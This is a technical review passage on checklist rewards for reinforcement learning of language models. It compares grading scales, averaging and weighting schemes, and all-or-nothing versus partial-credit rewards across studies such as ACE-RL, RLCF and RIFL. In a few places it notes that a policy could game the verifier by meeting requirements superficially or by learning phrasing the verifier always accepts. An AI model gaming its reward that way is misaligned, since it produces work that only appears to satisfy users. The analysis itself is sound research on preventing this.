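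Huang and colleagues still ask their judge for three verdicts but give credit only for full satisfaction. In validating the benchmark, they report a macro-F1 of 0.893 between the judge's labels and people's, well above anything in *ResearchRubrics*. The type of item probably explains much of the difference. Their judge checks whether a report covers a particular relationship between two topics, drawn from Wikipedia, while *ResearchRubrics* also has items on how well a report synthesizes its sources and how clearly it communicates. Items about the ending of a story are closer to those on synthesis and clarity, so 0.893 would be an optimistic guess for ACE-RL.

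Macro-F1 is also limited as a guide to rewards because it ignores the size of a disagreement. When a person would grade an item "not met", grades of "partially met" and "fully met" count as equally wrong, although the first adds 0.5 to the item's grade and the second adds 1. In an invented example, a three-level verifier matches people on 60 of 100 items, is one level off on 36 and two levels off on 4, for an average error of 0.22. A yes/no verifier matches people on 76 items and is off by 1 on the other 24, for an average error of 0.24. The three-level verifier gives a slightly more accurate reward even though it agrees with people much less often.

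Kwok and colleagues measured the size of a reward model's errors on videos of robots handling objects. The average gap between its scores and human scores fell from 1.11 to 0.72 when they replaced discrete scores with probability-weighted ones. But the new version also averaged eight evaluations of each video, so an unknown part of the improvement comes from repetition.

Grading scales can vary even within a single paper. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which also concerns deep research agents, evaluates reports on one benchmark with five levels per item (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and on *ResearchRubrics* with yes/no grades.

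### The missing training experiment

A verifier's agreement with people is only indirect evidence of how its grades affect training. None of the studies described here tests that effect directly by training two policies on the same instructions and checklists, with the same verifier, and changing only which grades the verifier may give.

On WritingBench, a benchmark of long writing tasks scored out of 100, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.04 before training, 78.57 after training with ACE-RL and 70.28 after training with a holistic judge. Qwen3-8B was the grader in both cases. But the holistic judge had neither the checklist nor the three grades, so the eight-point gap can't be attributed to the middle grade. The checklist may well account for nearly all of it.

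RLCF has a cleaner control that supports the same conclusion. It also trained a policy with a judge that scored whole responses from 0 to 100, again averaging 25 samples, using a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. That policy lost about two points on both IFEval and InFoBench, whereas training with the checklist improved both scores. Both runs used the same scale, so a fine scale was not enough to make training work.

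Probability-based scores have also served as rewards. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and added their verifier's score for the quality of the reasoning to the usual reward for a correct answer. The extra score helps when every answer in a group is wrong and so gets the same usual reward. The policy reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps, but the comparison was with a reward that had no reasoning score. Su, Yu and colleagues, in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, also train on soft, probabilistic rewards, but their verifier compares each answer with a known correct one, which doesn't exist for a task like writing a story.

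It is therefore still unclear whether ACE-RL's middle grade helps, and the answer depends largely on how often the verifier uses it. If Qwen3-8B rarely chooses "Partially Met", the scale is yes/no in practice. If it chooses "Partially Met" for almost every serious attempt, which the prompt's wording of "Not Met" somewhat encourages, most items stop distinguishing a decent story from a poor one, and a policy can get half credit by addressing each requirement only superficially.

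## Averaging the grades into a reward

GRPO needs one number per response, so a training method has to combine the verifier's grades. ACE-RL takes their plain average and then averages the result with a separate score for length.

### ACE-RL's formula

For a response y and a checklist of N items, the checklist reward is

R_C(y) = (1/N) × [s(y, c₁) + s(y, c₂) + … + s(y, c_N)],

where each s is the verifier's grade on one item: 0, 0.5 or 1. The length reward depends on how far the response's length, L_y, is from the target, L_t, as a fraction of the target. With δ = |L_y − L_t| / L_t,

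R_L(y) = 1 if δ ≤ 0.2, and exp(−0.5 × (δ − 0.2)) if δ > 0.2.

A response within 20% of its target length therefore gets the full length reward, which decays exponentially beyond that. The total is the equal average of the two parts:

R(y) = ½ × [R_L(y) + R_C(y)].

Another story written for the O. Henry request centers on a struggling couple, uses the characters' names consistently and sets up its ending early, so it earns a 1 on each of those items. It gets 0.5 for the reversal, which is easy to guess, and 0 on the last item because the word "poor" appears throughout. The checklist reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.70. The story runs to 4,500 words instead of 3,000, so δ is 0.5 and the length reward is exp(−0.15), or 0.861. The total reward is 0.78.

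The length penalty is mild. Cutting this story to 3,600 words would raise its reward to 0.85, while removing the banned word would raise it to 0.88. The penalty is even milder for short responses, because they can't miss the target by more than 100%. Even an empty response would get a length reward of 0.67. A 1,200-word story, which is less than half the requested length, would lose 0.09 of its total reward, slightly less than it would lose for failing one item out of five.

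### Different stories with the same reward

A story that half-meets all five items gets a checklist reward of 0.5. So does a story graded 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which fully meets two items and completely fails two others. If both stories are the right length, training favors neither.

Such ties are common with short checklists. Five items with three possible grades each can produce 243 sets of grades but only 11 averages, and 51 of the sets average 0.5. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls this reward ambiguity and describes it for yes/no grades, where two responses can meet entirely different requirements and still get the same score. A middle grade adds more ways for different sets of grades to have the same average.

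Averaging also lets a gain on one item cancel an equal loss on any other. If the ending improves from half-met to fully met while another item slips from half-met to unmet, the reward stays the same. A user who banned a word outright probably wouldn't accept a better ending in exchange for seeing that word used.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of its group:

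A_i = (R_i − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G),

where G is the number of responses, 32 in ACE-RL. Every token in response i then gets the same advantage. Adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number. If all 32 stories are within 20% of the target length, for instance, the length reward drops out completely and the policy learns only from the grades.

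*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for instructions whose responses all get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, which wastes computation but does no harm, whereas a group with almost equal rewards can harm training.

Suppose 32 equally good stories each deserve a reward of R, but the verifier wrongly gives one of them "Fully Met" instead of "Partially Met" on a single item. On a five-item checklist, this half-step error raises that story's total reward by ε = 0.05. The group's mean is now R + ε/32, so the misgraded story is 31ε/32 above it. The standard deviation is ε√31/32. Dividing the first by the second gives the story an advantage of √31, or about 5.6 (5.5 with the sample standard deviation). The other 31 stories each get an advantage of about −0.18.

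The advantage does not depend on the size of the error. With 20 items on the checklist, the same mistake would raise the reward by only 0.0125, but the advantage would still be about 5.5. The advantage would also be about 5.5 if the story really were outstanding and earned a reward of 1.0 while all the others earned 0.5. If half the group were truly better than the other half, the better stories would have an advantage of just 1.

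The error matters much less when the responses in a group really differ. If the rewards already have a standard deviation of 0.1, an undeserved 0.05 raises one story's advantage by roughly 0.5. The error is amplified most when responses are nearly equal, which probably happens more often late in training, once most of them meet most of the items. Larger groups also magnify a lone error more, since the resulting advantage grows with the square root of the group size and would be about 2.6 with 8 responses.

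In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how such inconsistencies affect training. They had the same grader score the same groups of responses twice and compared the resulting policy updates. Because each response's advantage is calculated using the group's mean and standard deviation, a change in one score shifted the advantages of the whole group. Sometimes the two gradings pushed the policy in opposing directions.

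They address this by learning from past double gradings how much the advantages tend to shift, then skipping groups whose update might reverse. They tested this on a mix of chat, writing, medical and other tasks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. About 5% of the updates they kept conflicted with the second grading, compared with 15% when they discarded the same number of groups at random. The trained model averaged 60.3 over ten benchmarks, against 55.4 with ordinary GRPO and 54.8 with random discarding. Grading twice exposes only inconsistency, so it misses mistakes that the verifier makes both times.

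### Weighting items by importance

The plain average gives the O. Henry ending the same weight as consistent names. A story that has no reversal but meets the other four items gets 0.8, while one with an excellent reversal that fails two minor items gets 0.6. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes this problem as minor items together outweighing an essential one. It also notes that overlapping items reward the same property twice. In this checklist, "ends with a reversal" and "sets up the reversal earlier" partly overlap.

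A weighted average like RLCF's can correct this. If the reversal had a weight of 100 and the other four items 25 each, the story without a reversal would drop to 0.5 and the story with one would rise to 0.75.

How much each item counts depends on the verifier as well as on the item's weight. Suppose the verifier gives an average grade of 1 to stories that avoid the word "poor" and 0 to stories that use it, but distinguishes endings less clearly, averaging 0.7 for real reversals and 0.5 for failed ones. Meeting the first item raises the expected grade by 1, while meeting the second raises it by only 0.2. With equal weights, the banned word has five times the influence of the ending. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference in average grades the item's reward gain. An item's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

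Trying to fix this by rescaling the scores so that every item has the same gain can make the rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tested this on a dataset with a known correct label for each item. Their judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and its scores were computed from the probabilities of answering yes and no. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% after rescaling. This is partly because rescaling multiplies the noise along with the signal. In the example above, raising the ending's gain from 0.2 to 1 would also make every random error about endings five times as large.

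The researchers also tested the dataset's official importance weights with two judges and five ways of converting scores. Compared with equal weights, the official ones improved the ranking in four of the ten cases, worsened it in four and made no difference in two. These results are weak evidence against importance weights, because the test's reference ranking was based on how many items each response met, regardless of their importance, which would favor equal weights.

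Their training experiment is more informative because it changed only how the scores were combined. They trained the Mistral model on writing prompts with 31 or 32 checklist items each, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training with the average of the raw scores as the reward, and 52.2 when unusually high and low scores were capped before averaging. These are averages of three runs, which varied by well under a point. ACE-RL's grades are already limited to between 0 and 1, so capping would probably help them less. But the result shows that two policies trained with the same judge and checklists can score more than six points apart.

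ACE-RL has the opposite problem, too few distinct values. When Fan and colleagues reduced the Mistral judge's scores to yes or no, the share of response pairs it ranked correctly fell from 93.5% to 74.1%, with ties counted as failures. The larger Qwen judge's share fell much less, from 96.9% to 91.0%. Three grades should produce fewer ties than two, but the experiment didn't test a three-grade scale.

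### Weighting items by how well they separate responses

Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, choose the weights from the grades themselves. Their method, DIVA (short for "discriminative variance weighting"), gives more weight to items on which the responses in a group differ. For yes/no grades, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) writes the reward as

R_i = Σ_j (V_j + ε) G_ij / Σ_j (V_j + ε),

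where G_ij is 1 if response i meets item j and 0 otherwise, V_j is the variance of that item's grades across the group, and ε is a small constant that keeps the weights above zero. If a share p of the responses meets the item, V_j is p(1 − p), which is largest when the group splits evenly.

Suppose 16 of 32 stories have a proper reversal and 31 avoid the word "poor". The variances are 0.25 and 0.03, so DIVA gives the reversal about eight times as much weight. Under the plain average, a story that has a proper reversal but uses "poor" would tie with one that avoids the word but lacks the reversal. DIVA strongly favors the first story.

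DIVA gives almost no weight to items that every response meets, but in GRPO this has no effect by itself. Such an item adds the same amount to every reward, so subtracting the group's mean removes it, whatever its weight. DIVA does change the relative weights of items on which responses differ.

This helps with some grading errors. A single mistake on an otherwise unanimous item gives that item a variance of 0.03, so the mistake counts for little if the responses also differ on other items. If the mistake is the *only* difference, its small weight cancels out as ε did, and the advantage is still about 5.5. DIVA can make matters worse when the verifier guesses at random on an unclear item, because about half the responses will pass and the item will get nearly the maximum weight. DIVA also gives a small weight to an item that only one story in 32 meets, even though that item might be what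 the policy most needs to learn.

Cook and colleagues report that training Qwen3-8B this way raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, beating both holistic reward models and earlier checklist methods. RLCF, however, did much worse than a conventional reward model on AlpacaEval. The policies and training procedures also differ, so the weighting may not explain the different results.

Item weights can also combine variance and importance. POW3R, another 2026 method that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* describes, starts with each item's importance points and adjusts them gradually, within set limits, according to how much the responses differ. It averages the items within each category before averaging the categories, so five overlapping items about style can't outweigh a single item about the plot if the style and plot items are in different categories.

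### Giving credit to particular tokens

Every method so far assigns a single advantage to the whole response. If a 3,000-word story is penalized for using "poor" once, the penalty applies equally to all 3,000 words. *Rubrics to Tokens* directs part of the reward to the tokens that determined whether the response met each checklist item.

The researchers trained a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to a given checklist item. Its training data included responses that met an item and responses that failed it. They produced the failures either by having a model change a good response just enough to break the requirement or by leaving the requirement out of the prompt. A strong language model then marked the relevant passages.

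During training, each item gets a yes/no grade, from a program where possible and otherwise from DeepSeek-V3. A met item counts as +1 and an unmet one as −1, multiplied by each token's relevance. The method standardizes these values within the response and averages them over the items to get a token-level advantage. The final advantage is

A = A_response + 0.5 × A_token,

where A_response is the usual GRPO advantage. In one of the paper's examples, a response must not contain the word "ride". The discriminator's relevance scores rise sharply at "ride" in the offending text, so that word takes most of the blame.

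The table gives results for three policies trained on instructions with several constraints. In the ordinary runs, the reward was the share of checklist items the response met. IFEval is the percentage of prompts on which the response met every code-checkable constraint. AdvancedIF is the same percentage, except that a model judges whether the response met the constraints.

| Policy | Benchmark | Before training | Averaged reward | Averaged reward plus token credit |
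|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 83.4 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvancedIF | 44.3 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 69.7 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvancedIF | 29.5 | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | IFEval | 70.6 | 68.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | AdvancedIF | 33.4 | 36.3 | 37.6 |

Token credit helped in all six comparisons, usually by one to three points. The gain fell outside that range for Llama3.2-3B on IFEval, where the averaged reward alone made the policy worse. In that run, training became unstable, accuracy dropped sharply, and the policy's outputs became more erratic. The researchers suspect reward ambiguity was the cause, since the run with token credit stayed stable. That's plausible, but the averaged reward improved both Qwen policies on IFEval.

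The method needs good relevance estimates. In a version with an all-or-nothing response reward, Qwen3-4B scored 85.2 on IFEval when trained with the discriminator's relevance scores, but random scores lowered its result to 70.4, far below its score before training. Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time.

Standardizing within a response may cause the same problem as standardizing within a group. If a story correctly avoids a banned word, no token is especially relevant, so all the relevance scores are close to zero. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation could turn meaningless differences into large advantages. The method also suits an item about a banned word, which is in one place, better than one about an ironic reversal, which depends on details from pages earlier. It's hard to say which tokens deserve credit for the reversal.

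### What ACE-RL's training achieved

Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen models using the plain average of the grades as the reward and Qwen3-8B as the verifier. Each 200-step run used 12,800 instructions, less than half of the training set. They left out the KL penalty, a common term that discourages the policy from drifting from its starting point, so the reward was the main influence on what the policy learned.

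They tested the results on two writing benchmarks. WritingBench has 1,000 tasks, and a model trained for scoring grades the responses against several criteria per task. Arena-Write has 100 requests from real users, and a judge model compares each response with those of six other language models. The Arena-Write figures below are the percentages of comparisons won.

| Policy | WritingBench: before | Holistic judge | ACE-RL | Arena-Write: before | Holistic judge | ACE-RL |
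|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.6 | 61.3 | 75.7 | 3.4 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1 | 70.3 | 77.5 | 8.0 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 70.3 | 78.6 | 15.6 | 43.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (thinking) | 69.3 | 76.1 | 79.9 | 35.6 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 72.4 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 38.9 | 60.2 | 67.7 |

ACE-RL outperformed the holistic judge, which was also Qwen3-8B, in every comparison. The gap was largest for the weakest policy and smallest for the two "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Qwen2.5-7B also did far better with ACE-RL than after supervised fine-tuning on long example responses, which brought it only to 62.1 on WritingBench.

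Length may confound the comparison with the holistic judge. Chen and colleagues describe that judge's prompt and model but don't say whether its training runs also used the length reward. If they didn't, some of ACE-RL's advantage comes from the length reward rather than the checklists. The length reward is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since the 7B policy's lead over the one trained with the holistic judge was nearly as large on WritingBench's criteria for style (7.6 points) and format (7.0) as on those for length (8.1).

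The choice of judges is a bigger reason for caution. The Arena-Write judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B, the same model that wrote the training checklists, and it may well give higher scores to a policy trained to satisfy them. WritingBench's own critic agrees with people more than 80% of the time, but it also scores responses against lists of criteria, much as the training reward did. After ACE-RL, the 1.5B model scored slightly higher on WritingBench than GPT-4o (75.7 against 75.5). It is unlikely to write better than GPT-4o, so the benchmark probably measures a narrower set of qualities, which training on checklists is particularly good at improving.

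Human raters also compared responses to Arena-Write requests and preferred the ACE-RL version of Qwen3-4B more often than both the original model and the version trained with the holistic judge. This supports the direction of the results, but only for one of the five policies.

Using Qwen3-4B as the verifier instead of Qwen3-8B hurt the 1.5B policy more than the Qwen3-4B policy. The 1.5B policy reached 71.3 on WritingBench instead of 75.7. The Qwen3-4B policy, trained on its own grades, still improved from 72.4 to 81.8, less than a point below its score with the 8B verifier.

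ACE-RL's self-graded result contrasts with that of Dash and colleagues, whose policy gained nothing from its own yes/no grades. Their policy was an older model without a thinking mode and may have been a worse grader. They also measured success with IFEval, where a program checks the answers, while the ACE-RL result comes from WritingBench, where a language model grades the writing. A policy that rewards itself for writing that merely looks good to a language model could improve on WritingBench without improving on IFEval.

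The wider spread of ACE-RL's rewards within each group doesn't explain its success by itself. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a wider spread doesn't produce larger advantages. Rewards of 0.70 and 0.72 train the policy as well as 0.4 and 0.8 if the better story reliably gets the higher reward. Grading the same responses twice would help show how much of the spread is noise, because random errors wouldn't repeat.

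### The same judge with and without a checklist

RLCF uses direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO makes the higher-scoring of two responses more likely relative to the other. It uses only the order of the two scores, so small and large differences count equally, and there is no group average to distort.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares several ways of choosing the better response, all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. IFEval scores here are averages of the benchmark's four measures.

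| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Same judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Same judge with checklists (RLCF) | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Grading responses on four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) lowered the IFEval score, and so did grading them with a single overall score. Splitting the judgment into parts was therefore not enough to match the checklist, and the items had to fit the instruction. RLCF also had the advantage of using small programs to check some items exactly, which probably helped most with the kind of constraints in IFEval.

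RLCF improved the policy by 6.0 points on InFoBench, which a language model scores, but one of the reward models came within a point of that gain. On IFEval, where programs check every constraint, RLCF improved the policy by 1.3 points, and no other method in the table improved it.

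## Partial credit compared with all-or-nothing rewards

A user who asks for six things usually wants all six. An averaged reward gives partial credit to a response that delivers five of them, while an all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every item and 0 otherwise. The all-or-nothing reward is closer to what the user wants, but a policy may score 1 too rarely to learn much.

### What each reward reinforces

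Suppose a policy meets each of six items with probability 0.7, independently of the others. It then meets all six in about 12% of its responses (0.7⁶). In a group of 8 responses, the size that Dash and colleagues used, there is a 37% chance that no response meets all six. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every response in such a group earns 0, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. *Rubrics to Tokens* calls this reward sparsity. With groups of 32, as in ACE-RL, the chance falls to 2%, but it would be 60% if the policy met each item with probability 0.5.

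The averaged reward almost always varies within a group of responses, but it also reinforces incomplete ones. In the same example, the average reward is 0.7, and the 42% of responses that meet five or six items score above it. GRPO makes these responses more likely, even though nearly three quarters of them miss one item. A response that misses one item gets an advantage of about 0.7, compared with 1.6 for a complete response.

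How much this matters depends on the task. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScopeIF* that a small deviation from a required format can break the software that parses the response. But a story that meets four of its five requirements is still worth reading.

Developers haven't settled on one approach. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open models, gives a positive reward only when a response meets every item, while *MDP-GRPO* (2026) rewards the fraction of constraints met. Both rely largely on constraints that a program can check, so doubts about the verifier probably don't explain the difference.

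### Bias and variance

Dash and colleagues analyze the trade-off mathematically for yes/no items. For a checklist of K items, let Y_k be 1 if the response truly meets item k and 0 if it doesn't. They define

- the strict target, S = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_K, which is 1 only for a complete response;
- the partial-credit target, S̄ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K) / K;
- the relaxation gap, Δ = S̄ − S.

The gap is 0 for a complete response and 0.83 for one that meets five of six items, since that response earns 5/6 in partial credit but 0 under the strict target. Dash and colleagues treat the strict target as the ideal because their benchmark counts a response as successful only if it meets every item.

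They then compare a holistic verifier, which gives one yes or no for the whole response, with a checklist verifier, whose K answers they average. Training pushes the policy toward a response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, so any error in the reward becomes an error in the update. They measure the expected squared distance between each verifier's update and the update that the strict target would produce. This error consists of bias, which remains however often the verifier repeats its judgment, and variance, which comes from randomness in the judgments.

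Averaging the judgments on a checklist reduces the variance of the reward. A single yes/no judgment has a variance of at most 1/4, reached when both answers are equally likely. The average of K independent judgments has a variance of at most 1/(4K). With six independent judgments, the maximum standard deviation therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.2.

The same bound holds for ACE-RL's three-level grades, since any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. If the verifier's grades for an item vary only between two neighboring levels, the bound falls to 1/(16K).

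The rest of the analysis is harder to extend to three levels. Two numbers describe the errors of a yes/no verifier. Sensitivity is the share of truly met items that it marks as met, and specificity is the share of truly unmet items that it marks as unmet. A three-level verifier needs a three-by-three table of how often it gives each grade to items that deserve each grade. Each row must add up to 1, so the table has six independent numbers instead of two. Partial grades also widen the gap, since a story that half-meets every item has a gap of 0.5 without fully meeting any of them.

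### When the verifier's errors go together

The 1/(4K) bound requires independent errors. If each judgment has variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

v × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

With six items and a correlation of 0.3 between judgments, the variance of the average score is 2.5 times what it would be if the judgments were independent, so the six judgments reduce noise only as much as 2.4 independent ones would. Adding items can't bring the variance below ρv, where ρ is the correlation and v is the variance of a single judgment.

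Dash and colleagues sent each item to the verifier in a separate call and asked for only "yes" or "no". This prevents one written judgment from influencing the next, which could happen in ACE-RL's single call. The judgments can still be correlated, because a verifier that misreads a story's ending may misgrade every item that depends on it.

The analysis also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for every response. This assumption fails if the policy learns phrasing that the verifier always accepts, and a longer checklist wouldn't help.

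### Two conditions for a better update

Let p and q be the holistic verifier's sensitivity and specificity, and p′ and q′ those of the checklist verifier on single items. Dash and colleagues prove that, with independent errors, the checklist's update is at least as close to the ideal one in two cases:

- the response meets every item, and p′ ≥ p;
- the response misses at least one item, and (1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q.

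The first condition is simple because complete responses have no gap, so only the verifier's tendency to reject good work matters. In the second condition, the response deserves 0, so any reward it earns is an error. The quantity being squared is the average checklist reward it earns, and 1/(4K) allows for randomness. On the right side, 1 − q is the chance that the holistic verifier wrongly passes the response.

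The researchers estimated these quantities by having Command R7B answer prompts before training and using IFEval's programs to check which constraints each response actually met.

| Verifier | Sensitivity, whole response | Sensitivity, per item | Specificity, whole response | Specificity, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.477 | 0.873 | 0.662 | 0.717 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.709 | 0.712 |

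The first condition holds comfortably for both verifiers. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, it rejected more than half of those that met every constraint.

Some of these rejections are defensible. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and a particular closing phrase. A response listing *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the programs' checks, but a holistic verifier might reject it on the grounds that the books are political fiction. The measurement counts this rejection as an error, even though it is based on genre, which the programs can't check.

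The second condition is harder to meet. Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of samples satisfy a version of the two conditions that considers only bias. For an incomplete response, this version requires a gap of at most (q′ − q) / (p′ + q′ − 1), which is about 0.09 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.005 for GPT-OSS-120B. On a checklist of ten items or fewer, meeting even one item makes the gap at least 0.1. The 81.5% therefore consists of responses that met every item or none, for which partial credit makes no difference. That would also explain why the percentage is the same for both verifiers even though one limit is about 18 times the other.

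The full condition is looser. With six items and GPT-OSS-20B's error rates, it covers incomplete responses that meet up to two items, which are only 8% of incomplete responses in the earlier example. For a response that meets five of six, the average checklist reward is 0.77, which gives a squared error of about 0.60 even without random noise, compared with 0.34 for the holistic verifier. Dash and colleagues also prove that when a response meets more than a certain share of the items, adding items can't make up for the bias. With these error rates, that share is about half. Measured by squared error, the checklist therefore does worse than the holistic verifier on near misses, the responses that benefit most from partial credit.

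However, the measure overstates the harm in GRPO. The analysis uses the same baseline for both verifiers, while GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any error common to all the responses in the group. The harm then depends on how reliably the verifier scores complete responses above incomplete ones.

GPT-OSS-20B's error rates on single items allow a rough comparison. If its errors are independent, a complete six-item response receives an average partial-credit reward of 0.87, and one that misses a single item receives 0.77. An all-or-nothing reward computed from the same grades would pass the complete response only 44% of the time, because all six judgments must be right, and the near miss 14% of the time. The all-or-nothing reward produces a larger gap between the two responses but is also noisier, so both rewards separate them by about 0.7 standard deviations. With a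 verifier this unreliable, the all-or-nothing reward is no better at telling complete responses from near misses, and it mostly does little to distinguish among weaker responses.

### Checklist and holistic rewards in training

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B for 500 steps with the averaged reward, using checklists from DeepSeek-R1. Its IFEval score rose from 73.89 to 84.20 with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and to 85.00 with GPT-OSS-120B. Training with a reward computed by IFEval-style rules raised it to 88.92. The learned rewards therefore produced roughly 70% of the improvement from exact checking, without access to the true constraints. Scores on the math benchmark MATH500 also rose slightly, from 87.6 to 89.6 and 90.2, although the training data contained no math.

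They also trained the same policy with holistic yes/no rewards from each verifier.

| Verifier | IFEval, checklist reward | IFEval, holistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 | 80.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 | 85.58 |

The checklist helped with the smaller verifier, as the analysis suggested it would when holistic judgments are noisy. With the larger verifier, the difference between checklist and holistic rewards is well within IFEval's sampling error. The holistic run did well even though the larger verifier had rejected 45% of correct responses before training. Occasional passes are enough for GRPO as long as better responses pass more often.

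The checklist reward in this experiment both divides the judgment into items and gives partial credit, so the experiment can't separate their effects. To isolate partial credit, a study has to keep the same item grades and change only the formula that combines them.

### RIFL's comparison of reward formulas

He et al. compared three rewards for RIFL: an all-or-nothing reward, a fractional reward equal to the share of items met, and a hybrid that averages the two. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, on roughly 10,000 prompts. The verifier, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, graded each item yes or no.

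The results below are the percentages of AdvancedIF prompts on which the response met every checklist item. The benchmark covers complex single instructions, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt, where a developer sets general rules for the model.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Carried context | System prompt | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
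| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average and improved scores in every category. The fractional reward beat it by eight points on carried context but left the policy almost 11 points below its starting level on complex instructions. With 400 to 740 prompts per category, differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. They could still come from chance variation between training runs, since each reward appears to have been tested in only one run.

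The hybrid's three category scores average 52.8, but He and colleagues report an average of 55.7, both in their first version in November 2025 and in the version published at the ACL conference in 2026. The reported average is identical to the hybrid's score on complex instructions, so one number was probably copied into the other's cell. The hybrid did worst of the three rewards if the average is wrong, but came second if the category score is wrong and should be 64.3. The all-or-nothing reward did best on average in either case.

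The all-or-nothing reward also helped a little outside AdvancedIF. He and colleagues report that scores rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge and from 84.8 to 88.8 on Arena Hard v0.1, a benchmark of open-ended requests, but barely changed on IFEval (89.9 to 90.0). They didn't test the policy trained with fractional rewards on these benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the all-or-nothing policy would still beat it there.

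### Why the all-or-nothing reward did better

He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward trains the policy to satisfy the whole checklist, which AdvancedIF also requires for a response to count as a success. The fractional reward might do better on a benchmark that counted individual items. The rate of complete success is very sensitive to small changes in how reliably the policy meets each item. If failures were independent, a drop in the per-item rate from about 93.5% to 91% would be enough to produce the fractional policy's decline on complex instructions.

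*Rubrics to Tokens* partially tests this explanation by comparing averaged and all-or-nothing rewards, both computed from yes/no grades, on three small policies. On IFEval, IFBench (a harder benchmark of code-checkable constraints) and AdvancedIF, the all-or-nothing reward produced more complete successes in seven of nine comparisons. It also did better in six of nine when the score was the share of individual constraints met, so the choice of score doesn't explain the whole advantage.

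Many of the differences are small. On AdvancedIF, Qwen3-4B met every item on 47.3% of prompts after all-or-nothing training and on 46.0% after averaged training, and it met nearly the same share of individual items (79.7% and 79.8%). The largest gap was for Llama3.2-3B on IFEval, which scored 76.2% with the all-or-nothing reward and 68.2% with the averaged reward. That gap reflects the unstable run with the averaged reward.

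He et al. also suggest that the fractional reward may be noisier because the verifier can misjudge individual items. This explanation is less convincing because the all-or-nothing reward uses the same judgments, and a single error can change it from 1 to 0.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes another way partial credit can hold a policy back. In its simplified model, training changes a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The logit of a common, mediocre response can therefore rise much faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

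Suppose an instruction has two constraints, and initially 2% of responses meet both, 48% meet only the easier one and 50% meet neither. With half credit for each constraint, the average reward is 0.26. The share of responses meeting only one constraint grows at a rate of 0.48 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.115, while the share meeting both grows at 0.02 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.015, almost eight times more slowly. With an all-or-nothing reward, only the share meeting both grows. Shang and colleagues prove that favoring mediocre responses can delay learning arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

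They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with the same two IFBench constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, the policy initially met the two at very different rates and still learned both quickly with partial credit, but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

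The theory assumes exact gradients, computed over all possible responses, but in practice the policy learns from samples. If 2% of responses are complete, about half of all groups of 32 contain none, and the all-or-nothing reward provides no learning signal from those groups.

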